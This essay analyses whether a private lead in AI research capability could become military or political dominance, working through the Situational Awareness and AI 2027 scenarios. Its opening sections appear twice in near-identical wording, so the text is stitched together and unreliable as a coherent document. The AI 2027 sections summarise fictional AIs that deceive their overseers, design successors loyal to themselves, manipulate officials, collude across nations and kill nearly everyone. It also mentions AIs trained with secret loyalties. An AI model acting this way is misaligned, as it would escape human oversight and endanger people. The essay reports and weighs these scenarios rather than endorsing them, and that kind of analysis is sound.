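# Converting privately held superhuman AI research capability into political and military power

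## What would it mean to turn AI research capability into power?

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. If one succeeds, its systems could help design better ones, which could do the same in turn, and the company might pull far ahead of its competitors within months. Some forecasters expect such a lead to give its holder military and political dominance, perhaps before most businesses have changed how they work. Two widely read scenarios, *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), describe this in detail. Sceptics reply that knowing how to do something is very different from being able to make other people obey. Someone has to build the weapon, an army has to learn to use it, a government has to be willing to use it, and adversaries can respond.

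The two camps disagree about conversion: the steps by which an ability to produce knowledge becomes an ability to compel, defend or govern.

### The superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher is an AI system that is better than the best human at all the cognitive work of AI research and cheap enough to run in many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, requires the system to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster. The company must also be able to use five per cent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) as it has human researchers. A company with 200 researchers would have 6,000 agents, each working at 30 times human speed. Research as a whole would speed up by much less, because experiments would still take time to run.

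A system could meet this definition without being a good general, diplomat or weapons designer. Kokotajlo and Lifland reserve "superintelligence" for a later milestone, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and they expect the superhuman researcher to help build it.

An intelligence explosion would carry a developer from one milestone to the next through a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, at a rising pace. The loop can run through better software, better chips and more chip factories. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use an improved algorithm almost at once, while a new chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. A software loop could therefore run inside one company's data centres, though nobody knows whether it will. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder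 Jack Clark (2026) reluctantly estimated a better than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved.

Outsiders might not see a developer turn its AI research capability into power. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as access to or use of an AI system "exclusively within the AI provider that developed it". A developer can do this whether or not it ever releases the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first. By 2026, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, developers were increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

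### What AI could do by December 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys them could break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents reached the result some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about a century of round-the-clock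 work, and each hour would have cost a few dollars.

That is roughly what "cheap enough to run in many copies" means in practice. The system is still not a superhuman AI researcher. It worked on mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups of agents. The proof also relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

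Credit for the solution is also disputed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI followed a direction it learned from them. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they released it. Whoever is right, a company that rents out research tools could also assign 10,000 agents to a problem close to one its customer is working on.

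The public could not use the model that found the proof. OpenAI was still training it, and called it "significantly more capable" than its GPT-6 Astra. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. So the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. It is harder to say how much stronger, because outsiders mostly find out when the developers choose to tell them.

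### Capability and power

Capability here means what the AI systems can work out, and power means their holder's ability to make others do things, stop them from doing things, or survive what they do.

The two results from the autumn of 2026 show that capability and power can be only loosely connected. For three days in September, only OpenAI had the answer to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and it could not have used that answer to make anybody do anything. Real fluids consist of molecules and do not reach infinite speeds, so, as Quanta Magazine notes, the result has no immediate practical consequences. A weakness in cryptography is also a piece of mathematics, but it is much closer to practical use because whoever can exploit it may be able to read or forge what others believe is secure. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat to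 the public. A count of theorems proved, or a score on a research benchmark, would not distinguish the two cases.

The most extreme degree of power is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined explicitly in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Later writers have adjusted this definition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* treats the advantage as dependent on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. It adds that dominating may be much harder than destroying, because a dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a leader who can neutralise any adversary quickly and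 at little cost, and then maintain an unassailable world order. It also cites a related term, "strategic monopoly", from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

Together, these set a demanding standard, requiring a position strong enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals combined, and to keep doing so. A holder can fall well short of this and still have large effects. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI developments could rupture the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely, which could happen without anyone becoming dominant.

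### The chain of conversion

Amadori and colleagues call the view that the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine". On this view, automated research produces a lead in AI that nobody can close, the leader uses that lead to develop new weapons and other technologies, and it then uses those to neutralise its opponents. They contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over a great many human tasks without giving any one actor a military technology that beats all the others.

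Most of the trouble is in the doctrine's middle step. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' complaint that even the most brilliant ideas have to make their way through procurement and production and into practice. It helps to take the step apart. Suppose that the leader hopes to find an enemy's missile submarines, which are valuable because they are so hard to find:

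1. **Research lead.** The leader's AI is well ahead of its nearest rival's.
2. **New knowledge.** The AI works out a better way to detect submarines.
3. **Usable instrument.** Engineers build the detector, and it works at sea as well as in simulation.
4. **Adoption.** A navy buys enough detectors, trains crews and changes how it operates.
5. **Political authority.** Someone with the standing to threaten or attack the submarines decides to do it.
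6. **Compliance by opponents.** The enemy gives way, instead of building quieter submarines, relying on other missiles or striking first.

The chain has five transitions, and modest doubts about each compound. If each transition had an 80 per cent chance of success given success at the one before, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95 per cent each, it would succeed 77 per cent of the time, and at 50 per cent each, 3 per cent. I chose these inputs only to show the arithmetic. A low product shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because there is more than one chain, and because an AI good enough to get through one transition may well help with the next, so early success should raise the odds later.

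## What would it mean to turn AI research capability into power?

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. If one succeeds, its systems could help design successively better ones, and the company might pull far ahead of its competitors within months. Some forecasters expect such a lead to give its holder military and political dominance, perhaps before most businesses have changed how they work. Two widely read scenarios, *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), describe this outcome at length. Sceptics reply that knowing how to do something is very different from being able to make other people obey. Somebody has to build the weapon, an army has to learn to use it, a government has to want to use it, and opponents can respond.

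The two camps disagree about conversion: the steps by which an ability to produce knowledge becomes an ability to compel, defend or govern.

### The superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher is an AI system that is better than the best human at all the cognitive work of AI research and needs little enough computing power to run in many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, requires the system to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) as it has human researchers, using five per cent of its computing budget. A company with 200 researchers could run 6,000 agents, each working at 30 times human speed. Research as a whole would speed up by much less, because experiments still take time to run.

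A system can meet this definition without being a good general, diplomat or weapons designer. Kokotajlo and Lifland reserve "superintelligence" for a later milestone, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and they expect the superhuman researcher to help build it.

An intelligence explosion would carry a developer from one milestone to the next through a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, at a rising pace. The loop can run through better chips and more chip factories as well as better software. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use an improved algorithm almost at once, while a new chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. A software loop could therefore run inside one company's data centres, though nobody knows whether it will. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder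 Jack Clark (2026) reluctantly gave a better than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved.

Outsiders might not see a developer turn AI research capability into power, because the developer can use an AI system inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the system. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines this internal deployment as access or use "exclusively within the AI provider that developed it". According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), developers will use the most advanced systems internally first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that by 2026 developers were increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

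### What AI could do by December 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys them could break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents reached the result some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about a century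 around the clock, at a few dollars an hour.

That is roughly what "cheap enough to run in many copies" looks like in practice, but it is still not a superhuman AI researcher. The subject was mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups of agents. The proof also relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

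Credit for the work is also disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and that Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI followed a direction it had learned from them. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they released it. Whoever is right, a company that rents out research tools can also set 10,000 agents to work on a problem close to its customer's.

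The public could not use the model that found the proof. OpenAI called it "significantly more capable" than its GPT-6 Astra and was still training it. Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. So the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. It is harder to say how much stronger, because outsiders mostly learn this when the developers choose to tell them.

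### Capability and power

Capability here means what the AI systems can work out, and power means their holder's ability to make other people do things, stop them from doing things, or survive what they do.

The two discoveries show that a major research result can give its holder little power. For three days in September, OpenAI alone had the answer to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and it could not have used that answer to make anybody do anything. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine notes. A weakness in cryptography is also a mathematical result, and a count of theorems proved would not distinguish the two, but the weakness is much closer to practical use because whoever can exploit it may be able to read or forge what others believe is secure. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found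 pose no immediate threat to the public.

A decisive strategic advantage is at the far end of the scale of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Later writers have adjusted the definition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that dominating may be much harder than destroying, because a dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a leader who can neutralise any adversary quickly and at little cost, and then maintain an unassailable world order. It also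 cites a related term, "strategic monopoly", from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

Together these require a position strong enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals combined, and to keep that position. A holder can fall well short of this demanding standard and still have a large effect. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI developments could rupture the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely, which could happen without anyone becoming dominant.

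### The chain of conversion

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. As they describe it, automated research first produces a lead in AI that nobody can close. The leader then uses that lead to develop new weapons and other technologies, and uses those to neutralise its opponents. They contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over a great many human tasks without giving any one actor a military technology that beats all the others.

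Most of the trouble lies between having the lead and having the weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas have to make their way through procurement and production and into practice. It helps to take the process apart. Suppose that the leader hopes to find an enemy's missile submarines, which are valuable because they are so hard to find:

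1. Research lead: the leader's AI is well ahead of its nearest rival's.
2. New knowledge: the AI works out a better way to detect submarines.
3. Usable instrument: engineers build the detector, and it works at sea as well as in simulation.
4. Adoption: a navy buys enough detectors, trains crews and changes how it operates.
5. Political authority: someone with the standing to threaten or attack the submarines decides to do it.
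6. Compliance by opponents: the enemy gives way, instead of building quieter submarines, relying on other missiles or striking first.

This chain has five transitions, and modest doubts about each add up. If each transition had an 80 per cent chance of success given the one before, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95 per cent each, the figure is 77 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. These inputs are arbitrary, and a low product is not a forecast. An AI good enough to get through one transition may well help with the next, so an early success should raise the odds of later ones. Other chains could also lead to power.

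Some routes from research capability to power skip a step. Better analysis can help an admiral use existing ships more effectively, without building anything new. A cyber operation does need an instrument, but that instrument is code, which can be copied without a factory. If an AI's advice wins a political faction the government, the faction gains political authority directly, and control of the army with it. A small group might seize that authority by force if the AI systems its state relied on had a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition, trained into them, to serve that group. A holder that only wants to survive doesn't need anyone's compliance, because a working missile defence protects it whether or not its enemies agree to anything. These shortcuts have limits. The value of advice on deploying ships, for example, depends on what the ships can do.

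### A company, a faction or a state

Which links are missing depends on who holds the AI.

A company starts with the research lead and the new knowledge. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks that a company with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or devise exotic weapons to seize power. Today, though, a company has no army and no legal authority to coerce anyone, and it is subject to a government that has both. During a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while American forces were using its Claude model to support operations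 in Iran.

A faction is a group inside a company or a government, such as some executives with access to the strongest model or a president's inner circle. It may have access to the AI but no right to use it for its own ends. Its first opponents are its colleagues, so it needs secrecy more than new weapons. If it wins, it takes over whatever the institution already had, which for a government includes the armed forces.

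A state already has the forces, the budget and the legal authority, but it lacks the knowledge. Segal points out that the leading companies are mainly the ones able to build new models and understand their strengths and weaknesses. A government therefore has to buy, borrow or commandeer that expertise. China has for a decade pursued a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to speed the transfer of technologies such as AI from civilian developers to its armed forces. In the United States, the cryptographic discoveries suggest what a voluntary handover might look like. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and kept their methods from everyone else.

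### The CNAS framework

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a more developed account of conversion for states. Stokes assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks) exists and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Success in building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", he writes, and conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. The state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, in ways that were cost-effective compared with the alternatives. A superb AI-designed drone, for example, adds little to a country's power if its existing missiles do the same job for less.

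CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance:

- boosted economic growth and productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions or escape their direction
- downstream political effects

The list is wider than the dominance doctrine and includes outcomes that would hurt the leading state. Loss of control could ruin the state that reached AGI first, and political upheaval at home could weaken it. CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. A bid for dominance would have to succeed while only one state had AGI, but CNAS warns that the phases may blur because AGI's arrival might not be discrete or observable.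 The leading state could therefore waste part of its lead before it knew it was ahead.

CNAS accurately describes its method as "informed speculation". The framework is a good checklist of what to look for, but it isn't evidence of how likely any of it is. It also deals with governments and mostly leaves out cases where a company or faction holds the capability.

### Dominance without economic growth

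Growth comes first on the CNAS list, but a country may not need to get rich from AI before it can dominate others with it. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of everything an economy produces, so its growth speeds up only when AI has spread through a large part of ordinary work. A few instruments could decide a conflict while making up a tiny share of GDP.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* made this case in 2020, mainly about AI systems that escape human control, though people are in charge in some of its scenarios. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Automating ordinary jobs pays only once the AI costs less than the worker, but a political faction might spend a million dollars a day on one brilliant adviser. That is $365 million a year, less than 0.001% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Rival superpowers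 might also hoard their best research instead of selling it, which would hold back growth. And it takes years to design products, build factories and displace established firms, whereas power can be seized faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

Kokotajlo's larger precedent is European empire. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo advises against relying heavily on such analogies. A weakness of this one is that the conquests took two centuries, and the conquerors already had ships, guns and forts and knew how to use them. An AI developer with a lead of a few months would start with none of these.

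The argument does show that dominance could come before growth, provided a few instruments are enough. But a plan that calls for vast numbers of drones or missile interceptors would require manufacturing on a scale that would show up in GDP.

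## How do Situational Awareness and AI 2027 say the leader would win?

Both scenarios eventually call for manufacturing on that scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays, in June 2024. In one essay, he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will dominate everyone else militarily. He expects the leading state to win. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its outcome depends on a committee vote, and in one of the two endings no human wins.

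### Aschenbrenner's argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner starts after the intelligence explosion, when the leader has billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist. The leader sets them to work on weapons, and they make a century's worth of progress in military technology in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner illustrates this by replaying the twentieth century at that speed. An army would go from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear weapons a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

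The leader also has to make the weapons in quantity. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics, at which point robots can do all the labour, including building more robot factories. The leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year and would dwarf its rivals' within a decade. It could then produce "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Even nuclear weapons would not protect its rivals, because the leader could find and sabotage most of the weapons and shoot down the rest. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance".

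This is a long way from dominance without economic growth, since the growth is part of how the leader wins.

The argument also depends on a long lead. Aschenbrenner describes a century of progress in "less than a decade", which means that military research runs at no less than ten times its usual speed. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A lead of three months equals two and a half years, and plenty of armies are that far behind a rival in some technology and can still fight it. For three months to equal 20 years, military research, including prototypes and field tests, would have to run at 80 times its usual speed.

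Aschenbrenner also doesn't take a long lead for granted. He thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily get into American AI companies, and that if nothing changed, China would steal the key algorithms, or even the finished AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. He also wants the leader to use part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the explosion, which would come out of the same two years.

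He says less about who would order any of this. His argument is about states, chiefly the United States and China. In another essay in the series, he expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so he hardly discusses the problem of a company without an army.

### Winning before deployment

Aschenbrenner makes a separate and much bolder argument that a lead of only a few months could suffice. He writes that AI could go from roughly human level to substantially superhuman within months, and that perhaps the first superintelligences alone, "even before being broadly deployed, would be enough for a decisive advantage". He gives three examples: hacking that shuts down the other side's armed forces, drone swarms that threaten to instantly kill every opposing leader and their families, and biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups or for which only the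 attacker has a cure.

If this is right, most of the main argument is unnecessary, because the leader wouldn't need robot factories or a decade of growth. A company might also be able to win as well as a state could.

But of the three examples, only hacking could be done entirely from a data centre. For the drone attack, someone has to build the drones and get them close to every targeted leader undetected. For the pathogen attack, someone has to make the pathogen in a laboratory, test whether it behaves as the simulation predicted, and produce enough of the cure for their own side. The phrase "broadly deployed" refers to the AI. The side with the most advanced AI could keep it in a single building and still need workshops, laboratories and people willing to carry out the attack.

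*Situational Awareness* makes this claim in one sentence and doesn't estimate how long any of these preparations would take. The claim is much weaker than the rest of the essay, but it is the part that matters most to anyone worried about a private company seizing power.

### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition at best matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three to five times as many soldiers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, which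 put the coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and, he points out, were decisive without being "godlike".

The political scientist Stephen Biddle had examined this explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He agrees that the technology mattered but doesn't think it can explain such low losses by itself. US Marines also had very few casualties, though many of them fought in older tanks or thinly armoured vehicles. Biddle argues that better equipment let US forces punish Iraqi mistakes very severely. Units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging them in. The sand couldn't stop a shell, and it showed American gunners where to aim. The Iraqis also failed to post lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. In Biddle's computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis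 avoided these errors and also rose if the Americans went without their advanced equipment, so the lopsided result needed both the technology and the difference in skill.

If Biddle is right, the same technological lead would give less of an advantage against an opponent that makes fewer mistakes, and a leader couldn't count on China or Russia to fight as Iraq did. Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that superintelligent AI would supply skill as well as equipment, since it could plan the campaign and fly the drones. That may be true, but the Gulf War isn't evidence that AI would supply the skill.

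A bigger problem with the Gulf War analogy is that the American weapons had been in service for years. American aircraft were already dropping laser-guided bombs on North Vietnam in 1972, the M1 tank entered service in 1980, and the F-117 stealth aircraft followed in 1983. By 1991, the forces using these weapons had trained with them. Even so, the United States and its allies spent more than five months moving their forces to the Gulf, then bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the 100-hour ground war began. The war therefore shows how much a 20-year lead helps an army that already has the weapons, but it provides very little evidence on the disputed question of how fast a lead in the laboratory becomes one on the battlefield.

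The Gulf War is also a modest example of imposing one's will. The coalition achieved its goal of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### AI 2027 up to the vote

*AI 2027* gives a more specific scenario, in which a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, mainly to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The scenario has two endings, which split in October 2027.

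| Date | What happens | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public and uses it for AI research. | OpenBrain's leaders. A small team, a few dozen US officials and a number of Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute. China steals Agent-2. | The President, who could nationalise OpenBrain but settles for tighter security. |
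| May 2027 | The President has seen an early Agent-3 in a briefing. Foreign allies know nothing about it. | OpenBrain and the White House. |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version. | OpenBrain and the White House. Trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain and fail. |
| August 2027 | The White House makes plans to take over the trailing companies' data centres and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack China's. | The President. |
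| September 2027 | OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. | OpenBrain on paper. Agent-4 already runs much of the company from day to day, including its cybersecurity. |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. | A new Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself but briefs government officials on them, because the executive branch "is basically the only actor that can stop them now". It does release Agent-3-mini to the public when competitors begin to catch up.

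In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher by September 2027, which makes its algorithmic progress about 50 times faster, but it has no military power of its own. The Pentagon has been signing contracts with OpenBrain since late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the work. Earlier in 2027, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for China's theft of an OpenBrain model. They do no serious immediate damage because China has disconnected its main AI site from outside networks.

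In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the President's support because officials are afraid of China. DeepCent is two months behind when the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain can go on using Agent-4. OpenBrain's worried researchers want to stop, but others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give away the American lead.

### The race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 is extremely good at office politics. It makes sure the committee sees evidence of its usefulness and none of its disloyalty, and the committee gives it more freedom.

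In the AI 2027 scenario, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly by December 2027, and nearly all of them do so for hours a day. It gives them excellent advice, slants some of it, and trades favours between them. AI 2027 deliberately avoids suggesting that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything, and says the story would work even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 could perhaps stage an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing institutions. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

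In AI 2027, weapons come only after this. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises them a way to counter those weapons within a few months. The commanders set aside their unease about taking humans out of the loop, and Chinese AIs persuade leaders in Beijing with the same argument. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives the usual rules and AI directs factory construction. Investors put in trillions of dollars, many workers move there for the high wages, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

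In 2029 the United States and China are both "bristling with new weapons", and neither has defeated the other. They agree to end the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations. But the American and Chinese AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In AI 2027, when China offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The United States is about three months ahead, but it never turns that lead into a victory over China, and American officials lose control of their own AI before the new weapons exist.

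### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a weaker but more transparent line of models called Safer. This reduces OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect what remains of it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The heads of the other companies cooperate because they get a place in the new structure. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again.

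An enlarged Oversight Committee now holds power. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. A few members fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by giving the AIs secret loyalties. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them and partly because the models' reasoning has become easier to read. Members can also see one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to enlist the AI in a plot.

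In AI 2027, the Safer-3 model sets out three options for dealing with China in February 2028: do nothing and fall behind, race to crush it at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. Both countries open special economic zones, OpenBrain starts buying car factories to convert, and the Pentagon gets first claim on the new robots. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of the superintelligent model Safer-4, instructed to improve public feeling about AI. OpenBrain and the government do not tell the public about those instructions.

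In AI 2027, the United States wins mainly through a deal between the two countries' AIs, and its robots play little part. China's AI, DeepCent-2, is secretly disloyal to China. In July 2028, without its government's knowledge, it offers to let the Americans have their way on Earth if the American AI, Safer-4, agrees to give it a share of the resources in space. The two AIs present the public with a peace treaty that both countries like. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup, which the AIs on both sides have planned for years, and much of the world joins a federation that the United States obviously controls.

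This is close to a decisive strategic advantage, but the United States gets it because Chinese leaders trusted DeepCent-2, which was not loyal to them. If it had been, the story would have needed a different ending. AI 2027 presents the race ending as the one that seemed most plausible, and the other as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, but it recommends neither.

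### What the stories assume

In *Situational Awareness*, the leader goes from research to weapons to victory with hardly anyone getting in the way. In *AI 2027*, people have to agree at nearly every stage. The President declines to nationalise OpenBrain, the committee votes, generals accept autonomous weapons, governments waive their rules, investors pay for the factories and workers build them. Most of them agree because they fear the other country, and in the race ending they are also advised by an AI that steers them towards agreeing. A sceptic could reasonably suppose that any one of these decisions goes the other way.

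In AI 2027, converting a lead in AI research into political and military power takes longer than the lead lasts. The superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027, and the US and China reach an arms deal ten months later in the slowdown ending and more than a year later in the race ending. DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is never more than a few months behind in the race ending and catches up for a time in the slowdown ending. China therefore has time to open its own economic zones and build its own weapons.

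*AI 2027* also gives hacking a much smaller effect than Aschenbrenner does. In its scenario, by February 2028 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI agents, better than top human experts at nearly everything, looking for ways to disrupt China's main AI site. They slow Chinese AI progress by 40 per cent, which is a big effect but well short of shutting down China's armed forces. However, the attackers in Aschenbrenner's essay are full superintelligences, and their targets may be less well protected.

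None of this is evidence about what would happen. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it compares writing its later chapters to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The forecast is most useful for showing which steps two careful forecasters and their colleagues found they could not leave out.

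### How the authors have changed their minds

When the group began writing AI 2027, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late. By the time they published, they still thought 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a company's coding was 2030.

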